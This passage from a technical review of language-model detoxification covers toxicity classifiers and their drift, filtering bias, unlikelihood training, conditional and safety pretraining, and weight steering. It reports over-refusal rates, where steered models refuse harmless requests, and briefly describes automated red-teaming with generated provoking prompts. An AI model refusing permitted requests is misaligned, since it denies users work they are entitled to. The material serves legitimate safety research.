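On harmless prompts, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.44. The strictest training filter lowered it to 0.17, the output filter to 0.05, and the two together to 0.01. None of these methods uses an anti-expert, but the problem with them affects any method that relies on the same score.

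For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, with extra examples from the top of Perspective's scale. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so detoxification did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores predicted, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely toxic were harmless.

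Suppose Perspective flags 40 of 1,000 continuations, of which 30 are toxic and ten are harmless. A method that removes nine tenths of the toxic text and none of the false alarms leaves three toxic continuations and ten harmless ones. Beyond that point, a method can improve its score mainly by removing harmless text.

The harmless text that triggers false alarms has recognisable subjects. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Other false alarms occur because the test cuts continuations after exactly 20 tokens, which can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end. Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, since the raters' agreement was only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect.

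Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predict text about and by different groups. The strictest filter raised the loss per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity) by 0.90 on the most toxic web documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic, so perplexity rose by 146% and 19%. Overall, the filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

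On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for women. It also rose more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted these best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Detoxification can therefore create a bias that the original model didn't have.

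Filtering worsened an existing dialect bias, as it did in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English (AAE) and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in AAE.

Welbl and colleagues then used the tweets as prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective and human raters. The Perspective figures are toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations, while the human figures are average ratings, between 0 and 1, of single continuations. The columns can therefore be compared with each other, but the two kinds of score cannot.

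| Model and judge | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, Perspective | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filter, Perspective | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered, human raters | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, human raters | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the continuations of AAE prompts as clearly more toxic, both before and after filtering. The human raters saw no such difference, although with only 100 continuations per setting they could have missed a small one. A developer who relied on Perspective might have tried to close the gap with stronger detoxification, which would have further damaged the model's AAE.

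Perplexity can miss this kind of damage as well. Suppose an output filter keeps each text *x* of *n* tokens with a probability of at least *ε*. If *P* is the model's distribution before filtering and *P′* the distribution of the texts that remain, then

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln P'(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln P(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

This holds because filtering multiplies the text's probability by at least *ε*, and rescaling the remaining texts can only raise it. If a filter discards 99% of texts about actresses, the last term adds at most 0.046 for a text of 100 tokens, so perplexity rises by less than 5% even though the subject has almost disappeared from the output. A small gap in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a method is fair, though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

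### A scorer that changed

Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective changed its scores substantially. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

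Many of the old scores were wrong. In the newer version, the score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some prompts with inventive swearing rose from below 0.2 to nearly 0.9. The newer version was probably the better classifier, but a researcher who compares its scores with older ones is using two different measures.

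The maintainers of HELM, a public ranking of language models from Stanford, scored each model when they added it and kept the result, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. HELM was less than six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models with a single version. On the main toxicity measure, 13 scores changed, which altered the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

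Steering research has the same problem. In *Goodtriever*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the published continuations of several methods and reran DExperts. The table compares their figures with those Liu and colleagues reported for the same 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM).

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, 2021 | 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
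| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.02 |

The methods rank in the same order in both years, but the sizes of the improvements differ. DAPT lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability by 31% according to the 2021 scores, and by 64% when the same text was rescored in 2023. GPT-2 without steering scored 0.25 in 2023, so a new method with that score would be no improvement on it, even though it would seem to beat DAPT's published 0.36.

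Goodtriever is a variant of DExperts that uses the same formula but replaces the two trained models with searches through stored toxic and non-toxic comments. With GPT-2 Large, it scored 0.22 and 0.04. These scores are roughly tied with the 2023 scores for DExperts, though they would look like a large advance if compared with the 2021 column.

Rescoring the continuations isn't always enough, because most researchers still sort the prompts by their 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated those labels too, the models they tested looked more toxic than they had with the old labels, especially on toxic prompts. They advise researchers to publish their generated text, date every score, and treat results without published text as outdated.

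### What evaluators use now

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. Perspective remains in use until it closes at the end of the year. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a 2026 paper on detoxification, counts an output as toxic if Perspective scores it above 50%. *SGM* (2025) uses Perspective to evaluate models that process images as well as text.

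Others have switched to Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can download. Shao and colleagues used it to test DExperts on newer models, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses it with RealToxicityPrompts and a multilingual successor. A saved copy of Detoxify can't be silently updated, but testing DExperts with it is still circular, because its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, including the one used to train the expert and anti-expert in DExperts. They also warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent.

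Hartmann and colleagues also find faults in the other candidates. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for detecting harmful content, take their definition of harm from a prompt, so evaluators can adapt them to a community's standards. However, two studies that use different prompts measure different things.

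Many evaluators now ask a general language model to judge the output, and the choice of judge can change the result. Dong and colleagues' gains shrank when GPT-4o replaced a RoBERTa classifier. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system entered in a contest to rewrite toxic sentences. The system ranked first in several languages under the original automatic scores, but dropped to third when the organisers had a language model trained on human preferences rejudge every entry.

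For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with the version fixed and reported. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which can serve as a fixed reference for old results but don't cover text generated by new methods. After December 2026, a fair comparison between DExperts and a newer method will require the same classifier or the same people to score text from both.

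## How is avoidance trained into the weights instead?

Developers can also use toxic text to change the base model's weights, so that it needs no second model while it writes. Unlikelihood training penalises the model for giving marked tokens a high probability. Conditional pretraining trains the model on good and bad text under different labels, and the model then generates text under the good label. Weight subtraction trains a copy of the model on toxic text, measures how the copy's weights changed and subtracts that change from the original's weights.

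### Penalising marked tokens

Ordinary training raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the training text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for tokens that the model should avoid. If *C* is the set of marked tokens at a given position, the unlikelihood loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \ln\big(1 - P(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

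The loss grows with the probability that the model gives to a marked token. It is 0.01 for a probability of 0.01, 0.43 for 0.35 and 2.3 for 0.9. The full training loss combines it with the ordinary one, and a weight *α* sets the size of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition, not toxicity. At each position, they penalised every word that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. In a second stage, the model wrote continuations and training penalised the sequences it had repeated. The table shows results on Wikipedia text when the model always picks its most probable next word.

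| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Unlikelihood, marked words only | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The second stage took only 1,500 training steps. Crowd workers preferred its text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons, and perplexity hardly changed. The penalty can therefore remove a behavior from a model's weights with little extra training and little harm to its language modeling, at least when the behavior is as easy to identify as repetition.

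Toxicity is harder because the loss doesn't specify what should replace a marked token. For a single marked token with probability *P<sub>c</sub>*, one step of training on the penalty alone pushes the logits in these directions:

$$\text{marked token: } -P_c \qquad\qquad \text{any other token } v\text{: } \; +\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}\,P_v$$

The logits of the tokens that were already most probable therefore rise the most. In the running example, suppose that "her" is marked after "he grabbed". If the logits move by exactly these amounts, "her" falls from 35% to 24%, "his" rises from 40% to 48%, and "the" rises from 24% to 27%. The ratio of "his" to "the" rises from 1.67 to 1.82 and keeps rising with further steps, whereas self-debiasing would not have changed it.

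In the repetition experiments, the correct next word is always known, so the ordinary part of the loss trains the model to produce it instead of the repeated word. A toxic sentence doesn't provide a correct next word, because its next word is the one to avoid. When Korbak and colleagues later applied unlikelihood training to toxicity, they used the ordinary loss on acceptable sentences and penalised every token in the toxic ones. Training on "You are an idiot" this way penalises "You", "are" and "an" as well as "idiot".

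An anti-expert would cause less trouble here because a matched expert also gives "You" a high probability, so the two cancel. Unlikelihood training also changes the model permanently, whereas a user can turn subtraction off. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, making "her" less likely in one sentence can affect unrelated sentences, such as one about her bicycle.

### Learning good and bad text under labels

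Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested several ways of using toxic text during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their main method, conditional pretraining, works as follows:

1. A program splits each training document into sentences, and a classifier scores each sentence for toxicity.
2. The program puts a label in front of every sentence, "good" if it scores below a chosen toxicity threshold and "bad" otherwise.
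3. The model trains on all of the text, labels included, with the ordinary loss.
4. To generate text, the program starts with the "good" label.

For a document with sentences *x*<sup>1</sup> to *x*<sup>n</sup> and labels *c*<sup>1</sup> to *c*<sup>n</sup>, training maximises

$$\ln P(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

This method uses CTRL's idea but labels each sentence, which Korbak and colleagues found worked much better than labelling whole texts. A single insult in a long article doesn't cause the rest of the article to be labelled bad. Sentence labels also avoid much of CTRL's drift towards a particular kind of writing, because the good and bad sentences come from the same documents.

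In theory, generating under the good label gives the same result as discarding toxic texts. DExperts' expert is also meant to model only non-toxic text, but it did poorly on its own. It was fine-tuned on harmless comments after GPT-2 had already been pretrained on unlabelled web text, whereas a conditionally pretrained model learns the difference between toxic and harmless text from the start.

Korbak and colleagues compared this method with four others:

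- Filtering discards documents whose average score is too toxic and trains for several passes on the rest.
- Unlikelihood training penalises every token in a toxic sentence.
- Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight in the ordinary loss that shrinks as its toxicity rises.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the score that the model would have expected.

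In reward-weighted regression, a sentence with reward *R* has the weight

$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

where *R* is minus the toxicity score and *β* controls how much it matters. At *β* = 1, a sentence with the maximum toxicity score of 1 still counts 37% as much as a harmless one. The model learns less from toxic text, but nothing teaches it to treat such text differently.

All the models used GPT-2 Small's design, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged their toxicity scores. To measure capability, they compared each model's predictions with GPT-3's and tested how well each model predicted the last word of a passage.

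| Method | Toxicity | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.0141 | Baseline |
| Conditional pretraining | 0.0011 | Closest to GPT-3 of the five methods; last-word accuracy slightly above baseline |
| Filtering | Second lowest | Some loss in last-word accuracy |
| Unlikelihood training | Much lower than baseline | Very low last-word accuracy |
| Reward- and advantage-weighted regression | Slightly lower than baseline | Large loss |

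Conditional pretraining cut the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13 and barely reduced the model's capability in these tests, though its text was somewhat less varied. Filtering out toxic text reduced capability more and lowered toxicity less, which supports keeping that text in the training data.

The score deserves some caution because Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label the training sentences and to judge the models. This makes the test as circular as those of many steering methods.

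Another test used an InstructGPT model to write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies. Over ten rounds, it built on the prompts that had worked best. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxicity in this test, and it also did well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Given its poor last-word accuracy, part of this robustness may come from the model becoming generally less able to follow the prompt. No method stopped the attacks, and the toxicity of the replies was still rising after ten rounds.

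Another experiment tested whether the labels have to be there from the start. Korbak and colleagues trained models without labels on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then added labels for the rest. Both models ended up clearly more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout. Late labels also worked less well at preventing leaks of personal information, where the score rose from 0.0013 with labels throughout to 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. Even that last tenth is far more training than fine-tuning usually involves.

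Labelling every sentence takes relatively little compute, because the classifier can be much smaller than the language model. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 report describes good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Their own experiments don't show whether the full benefit carries over to much larger models.

### A tag that also guides decoding

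*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a label to detect harmful text, whereas conditional pretraining uses its labels to request good text. A special tag is inserted at random positions in harmful training text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text, so the model learns to predict the tag when a passage is harmful. The method also relies on decoding, during which a program checks how probable the tag is and avoids continuations that make it likely.

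A perfectly trained model would give the tag a probability of roughly 5% when it was certain that a passage was harmful. A tag probability of 3% would then mean a chance of about 60% that it is. The search, called Safe Beam Search, relies only on the ranking of these probabilities. At each step it does the following:

1. It extends each text it is considering with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
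3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the texts that are most probable under the model.

Suppose the search keeps one text at a time and the tag probabilities in the running example are 0.4% after "his", 3% after "her", 0.3% after "the" and 0.1% after "xylophone". The program discards "her" and "his", then picks "the" because it is far more probable under the model than "xylophone".

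The program makes its final choice using the model's own probabilities, so it can't pick an absurd word just because the word looks harmless. But it always discards half the candidates, so it throws out good words like "his" in a harmless story and still keeps half the candidates when all of them are harmful. The search also takes more computation than ordinary generation because it must run the model on every candidate to see whether the tag would follow.

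Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and also changed the rest of the training data. They rewrote mildly harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and turned those refusals into educational articles. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after every model had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and had trained briefly on harmless mathematics problems.

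| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With the tag added | about 8% |

Filtering out all harmful text made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful patterns can't learn how to respond to them. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument for keeping bad text in the training data, although the harms here are mostly dangerous requests rather than insults. The tag accounts for about 12 points of the 30-point drop, and the changes to the data account for the rest.

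The mathematics training exposes a weakness of late safety training. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Afterwards, the models with ordinary pretraining complied almost four times as often, although nothing in the mathematics data encouraged them to. The models with safety pretraining changed much less.

Maini and colleagues also report that the tag works far better when pretraining includes it. A model that saw the tag only during instruction training complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the full method. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the first model had ordinary pretraining and started from a higher compliance rate, 38.8% rather than 20.0%. The early tag still had a much larger proportional effect. It cut compliance by about 12 percentage points, more than half, while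 the late tag cut it by about 9 points, or roughly a quarter.

The best time to introduce tagged and rewritten material depends on how the model will generate text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, starting pretraining on safe text and adding this material at different points. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models were safest when the material was added after 20% or 60% of training, but with Safe Beam Search they were safest when it was included from the beginning. Models that saw the material earlier also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal representations, which may be why the tag guides them better. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% with the earliest start and 36.1% with only safe text.

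### Applying a change of weights in reverse

Pretraining a model again is too expensive for most people who want to change one. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start from an existing model and, like DExperts, fine-tune a copy on toxic comments. They then subtract the original model's weights from the copy's. The result, which they call a task vector, records how each weight changed as the copy learned to be toxic. Moving the original weights the opposite way should make the model less toxic:

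$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

Here *θ* stands for all the weights of the original model, and *λ* is the steering strength. For example, if toxic training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then *λ* = 1 lowers the original 0.50 to 0.47.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large and the Civil Comments data, counting comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 as toxic and those below 0.2 as non-toxic. Detoxify scored 1,000 texts from each model for toxicity, and perplexity measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles.

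| Method | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic change reversed | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

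Reversing the change cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 and barely affected perplexity. It also beat training on non-toxic comments, which left 18. The random change had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. With so few toxic texts, the ratio between the methods is uncertain, but the drop from 48 is too large to be chance.

Gradient ascent also uses toxic text directly. It runs ordinary training backwards to lower the probability of the toxic comments. This destroyed the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion, so its low share of toxic texts means little. The formulas suggest why unlikelihood training is gentler. Its push on a bad token's logit equals the token's probability *P<sub>c</sub>*, so the push fades as the token becomes less likely. In gradient ascent, the push is 1 − *P<sub>c</sub>*, which grows toward 1 as the token becomes less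 likely. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a second loss that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones.

Reversed task vectors also have limits. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), too large a *λ* can damage general abilities, and the effects may differ between demographic groups. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain reversal on LLaMA-2-7B failed to reduce toxicity effectively without harming other abilities. Plain reversal also removes changes that fine-tuning on almost any text would cause, so, like DExperts without an expert, it subtracts more than toxicity. The paper instead compared the toxic vector with those from seven unrelated models, some trained on physics books or Roman novels, and subtracted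 only what was unique to the toxic one. This lowered toxicity while preserving accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.

### Two copies trained in opposite directions

A matched pair of models can remove the shared part more simply. In contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced in 2025, one copy of the model trains on the wanted behaviour and another on its opposite. The difference between their weights then steers the original:

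$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

The two copies play the parts of DExperts' expert and anti-expert, so weight changes that they share cancel out.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, built their own version of the method to make chat models refuse harmful requests. They trained two copies of a model on the same requests, one with refusals as answers and the other with answers that begin to comply. They found that steering all the weights can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so they proposed changing only a "circuit" of the weights with the most influence on refusals, which made up less than 5% of the total. To find the circuit, they estimated how much each part of the model affects whether its next token looks like the start of a refusal.

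The table gives their results for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmful requests refused. The unsteered model refused 0.4% of the harmless requests.

| Type of harm | All weights, *λ* = 1 | All weights, *λ* = 1.5 | All weights, *λ* = 2 | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 | 2.8 / 90.8 |
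| Hate | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 | 1.2 / 91.0 |
| Health | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 | 9.6 / 52.2 |
| Legal | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 | 11.2 / 36.8 |
| Sexual | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 | 3.2 / 74.2 |

For health, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increased the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4% to 40%. At strength 2, it refused almost everything. Kasliwal and colleagues call this a cliff. Their main comparison uses a strength of 1.5, where steering all the weights looks much worse than steering the circuit.

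At a strength of 1, however, steering all the weights does about as well as steering only the circuit. For sexual content, it refused nine percentage points more of the harmful requests, with almost the same number of needless refusals. The sweep therefore supports the idea that the usable range of strengths is narrow more than the idea that steering all the weights is inherently less selective.

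For a fairer comparison, Kasliwal and colleagues also steered the whole family of weights from which their circuit was selected, not just the most influential ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering all these weights against crime led the model to refuse 15.4% of harmless requests, compared with 2.6% for the circuit, although both versions refused about 85% of harmful ones. This result was an exception. Across five types of harm on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the circuit led to fewer needless refusals in six cases and more in four. The average was 5.6% for the circuit and 6.8% for the unselected weights, and the crime result on Llama accounts for the entire gap. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence that selecting the weights helps is weak.

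### Why subtracting weights differs from subtracting logits

DExperts without an expert moves the base model's logits away from the anti-expert's, and a reversed task vector similarly moves the base model's weights away from the toxic copy's. The two methods would give the same result if logits depended linearly on weights, but a language model multiplies weights together across many layers, with non-linear steps in between.

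A hypothetical tiny model computes a token's logit by multiplying two weights, both equal to 1, so the logit is 1. Toxic training raises both weights to 2, so the toxic copy's logit is 4. The table compares the two kinds of subtraction at the same strength.

| Strength | Logit after subtracting logits | New weights | Logit after subtracting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
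| 2 | −5 | −1 and −1 | 1 |

Subtracting logits lowers the toxic token's logit in proportion to the strength. Subtracting weights also lowers it at first, but at a strength of 2 both weights are negative, so their product is positive and the logit returns to its original value.

A similar calculation works for any model. Let *z*(*s*) be a token's logit after moving a distance *s* from the original weights towards the toxic copy, so that *s* = 1 is the toxic copy itself. Near the original weights,

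$$z(s) \approx z(0) + as + bs^2$$

where *a* is the slope and *b* the curvature. Subtracting weights at strength *λ* means setting *s* = −*λ*. Comparing the two results gives

$$\underbrace{z(0) - \lambda a + \lambda^2 b}_{\text{subtracting weights}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(z(0) - \lambda(a+b)\big)}_{\text{subtracting logits}} \;=\; \lambda(1+\lambda)\,b$$

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the curvature has little effect and the methods give nearly the same result. This may be why simple reversal worked on GPT-2 Large. But the gap between the methods grows with strength, from 2*b* at *λ* = 1 to 6*b* at *λ* = 2. Curvature could also contribute to the sudden rise in refusals on Gemma, although softmax and the effect of one token on the next can produce sharp changes as well.

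Subtracting logits therefore guarantees that if the anti-expert favours one token over another more strongly than the base model does, the other token becomes more likely relative to the first. Subtracting weights doesn't guarantee this for any particular word, and its effects can only be found by testing the new model. Those effects also can't be limited to the base model's nucleus, because changing the weights alters all the predictions at once.

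The two copies must also have the same architecture as the base model, since each weight needs a counterpart. A small anti-expert therefore can't steer a much larger model through its weights, although it can through its logits. But the edited model runs at the original speed and needs no extra memory.

### What later training can undo

Further training can undo the effect of a change to the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering direction built into their weights. After further fine-tuning, the steered behaviour sometimes largely disappeared. On average, the fine-tuning had restored only 0.4% of the original weight pattern along the steering direction, and never more than 2%, so it had not simply reversed the edit.

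Fine-tuning changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but mostly in ways that didn't undo the edit. The old behaviour must have returned through other changes to the weights. A developer who inspects the weights after an update could therefore find the edit almost intact even though the old behaviour is back, so the only reliable check is to test the model's output again.

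## Which works better, decoding or training?

On the same base model, DExperts reduces toxic text more than further training on clean text does, but it also harms the model's general abilities more. Newer methods combine decoding and training by training a model on text or predictions produced by subtraction. Research on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget part of its training data, allows a stricter comparison because researchers can train a model without that data and check how closely each method matches it.

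### DExperts against training on clean text

In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tested both approaches on a GPT-3-like model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared DExperts with DAPT and with SGEAT, a training method of their own in which the model writes its own training data:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents.
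2. Perspective scores them, and the researchers keep the least toxic half.
3. The model trains further on that half.

In the version shown below, the model writes from prompts that tend to lead to harmless text. The researchers make these prompts by cutting the model's least toxic earlier documents in half. The table gives toxicity probabilities for RealToxicityPrompts. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts held-out text from its pretraining data, and accuracy is the average over nine tests of language understanding and common sense. The output filter generates several continuations and returns the least toxic one.

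| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 59% | 90% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DAPT | 43% | 79% | 33% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| SGEAT | 37% | 77% | 26% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| Output filter | 39% | 78% | 28% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DExperts | 18% | 47% | 11% | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| SGEAT and output filter | 21% | 58% | 11% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
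| SGEAT and DExperts | 14% | 40% | 7% | 20.21 | 44.9% |

Half as many prompts led to a toxic continuation with DExperts as with SGEAT. Human raters who scored a sample of the continuations ranked the models in the same order. The average maximum toxicity in their scores was 0.44 for the unchanged model, 0.36 for SGEAT and 0.28 for DExperts, so DExperts' lead isn't just a product of Perspective's biases.

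DExperts almost doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy by eight points, while neither training method reduced accuracy. On harmless prompts, SGEAT with an output filter matched DExperts at 11% toxicity and kept the model's accuracy, but it took four times as long as ordinary generation, compared with three times for DExperts. DExperts had a clear advantage only on toxic prompts.

The perplexity measurements may exaggerate the damage from DExperts. In the same study, a list of banned words had infinite perplexity because it sets some probabilities to zero. The nucleus cut in DExperts also gives zero probability to many words that people actually write, yet DExperts' perplexity was finite, so the researchers must have measured it without the cut, which is when subtraction distorts rare words most.

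Accuracy also fell unevenly. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, it fell only from 63.9% to 58.0%. On PIQA, which offers two solutions to an everyday problem, it fell from 73.7% to 52.6%, and on RACE, a reading test with four options, from 40.8% to 25.3%, both close to guessing. Such tests usually compare the probabilities of whole answers, so small distortions at many tokens add up. Text that DExperts generates with the cut in place may be less affected, but its steered probabilities are a poor way to rank answers.

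Training on the harmless Jigsaw comments used to train DExperts' expert raised the toxicity probability from 59% to 61%. The model also became slightly more toxic when trained on text it had generated after a prefix describing text that "does not contain" rude language. Training data generated after a prefix describing kind and respectful text worked better, and data generated without a prefix worked better still.

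Wang and colleagues also trained models of up to 530 billion parameters. Before detoxification, models of all sizes had toxicity probabilities between 57% and 59%, but the larger ones were harder to detoxify. SGEAT reduced toxic outputs by 37% in a model with 8.3 billion parameters but by only 27% in the largest one. In the large models, training small added layers and leaving the original weights unchanged gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity.

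### Using subtraction to write training text

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use subtraction once, to write a set of training texts, and then train other models on them:

1. They train a copy of GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech.
2. At each token, they subtract the copy's log probabilities from the original's and sample from the result. Only tokens that pass Li and colleagues' plausibility rule are allowed.
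3. They fine-tune any model they want to detoxify on the resulting text.

The second model needs no toxic copy of its own, and it can have a different vocabulary because the texts are ordinary words.

The method is closely related to reversing a task vector. Let *θ* be GPT-2's weights and *τ* the change that toxic training makes to them. If the change is small, the score of a text *x* is approximately

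$$\ln P_{\theta}(x) - \ln P_{\theta+\tau}(x) \;\approx\; -\,\tau \cdot \nabla_{\theta} \ln P_{\theta}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the weights move when the model trains on *x*. The score is high when this direction is opposite to *τ*, so training on high-scoring texts should undo some of what makes GPT-2 toxic. This argument applies only to GPT-2, because OPT and Falcon have different weights. Only an experiment could show whether the text would make them less toxic too.

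Lu and colleagues tested three such models with prompts from ToxiGen. Each cell gives toxicity probability, perplexity of the generated text, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%. The toxicity figures are for statements about disability, a subject not covered by the hate speech used in training.

| Method | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.82 / 17.3 / 34.4% | 0.53 / 10.7 / 39.3% | 0.49 / 8.6 / 41.7% |
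| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.65 / 28.2 / 35.4% | 0.25 / 28.7 / 37.9% | 0.35 / 9.9 / 39.7% |
| Reversed task vector | 0.56 / 25.9 / 30.7% | 0.47 / 32.7 / 29.9% | 0.47 / 9.4 / 41.0% |
| Training on ordinary GPT-2 text | 0.59 / 21.4 / 34.2% | 0.40 / 17.2 / 34.5% | 0.47 / 8.4 / 37.8% |
| UniDetox, high learning rate | 0.17 / 10.6 / 30.2% | 0.27 / 7.9 / 34.0% | 0.26 / 7.7 / 36.3% |
| UniDetox, low learning rate | 0.56 / 16.6 / 34.1% | 0.39 / 31.6 / 33.6% | 0.45 / 9.0 / 37.3% |

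Lu and colleagues conclude that UniDetox detoxifies all three models best. But on Falcon, DExperts has lower toxicity than UniDetox and more than three times the perplexity. They also ran the weaker version of DExperts, which has no expert.

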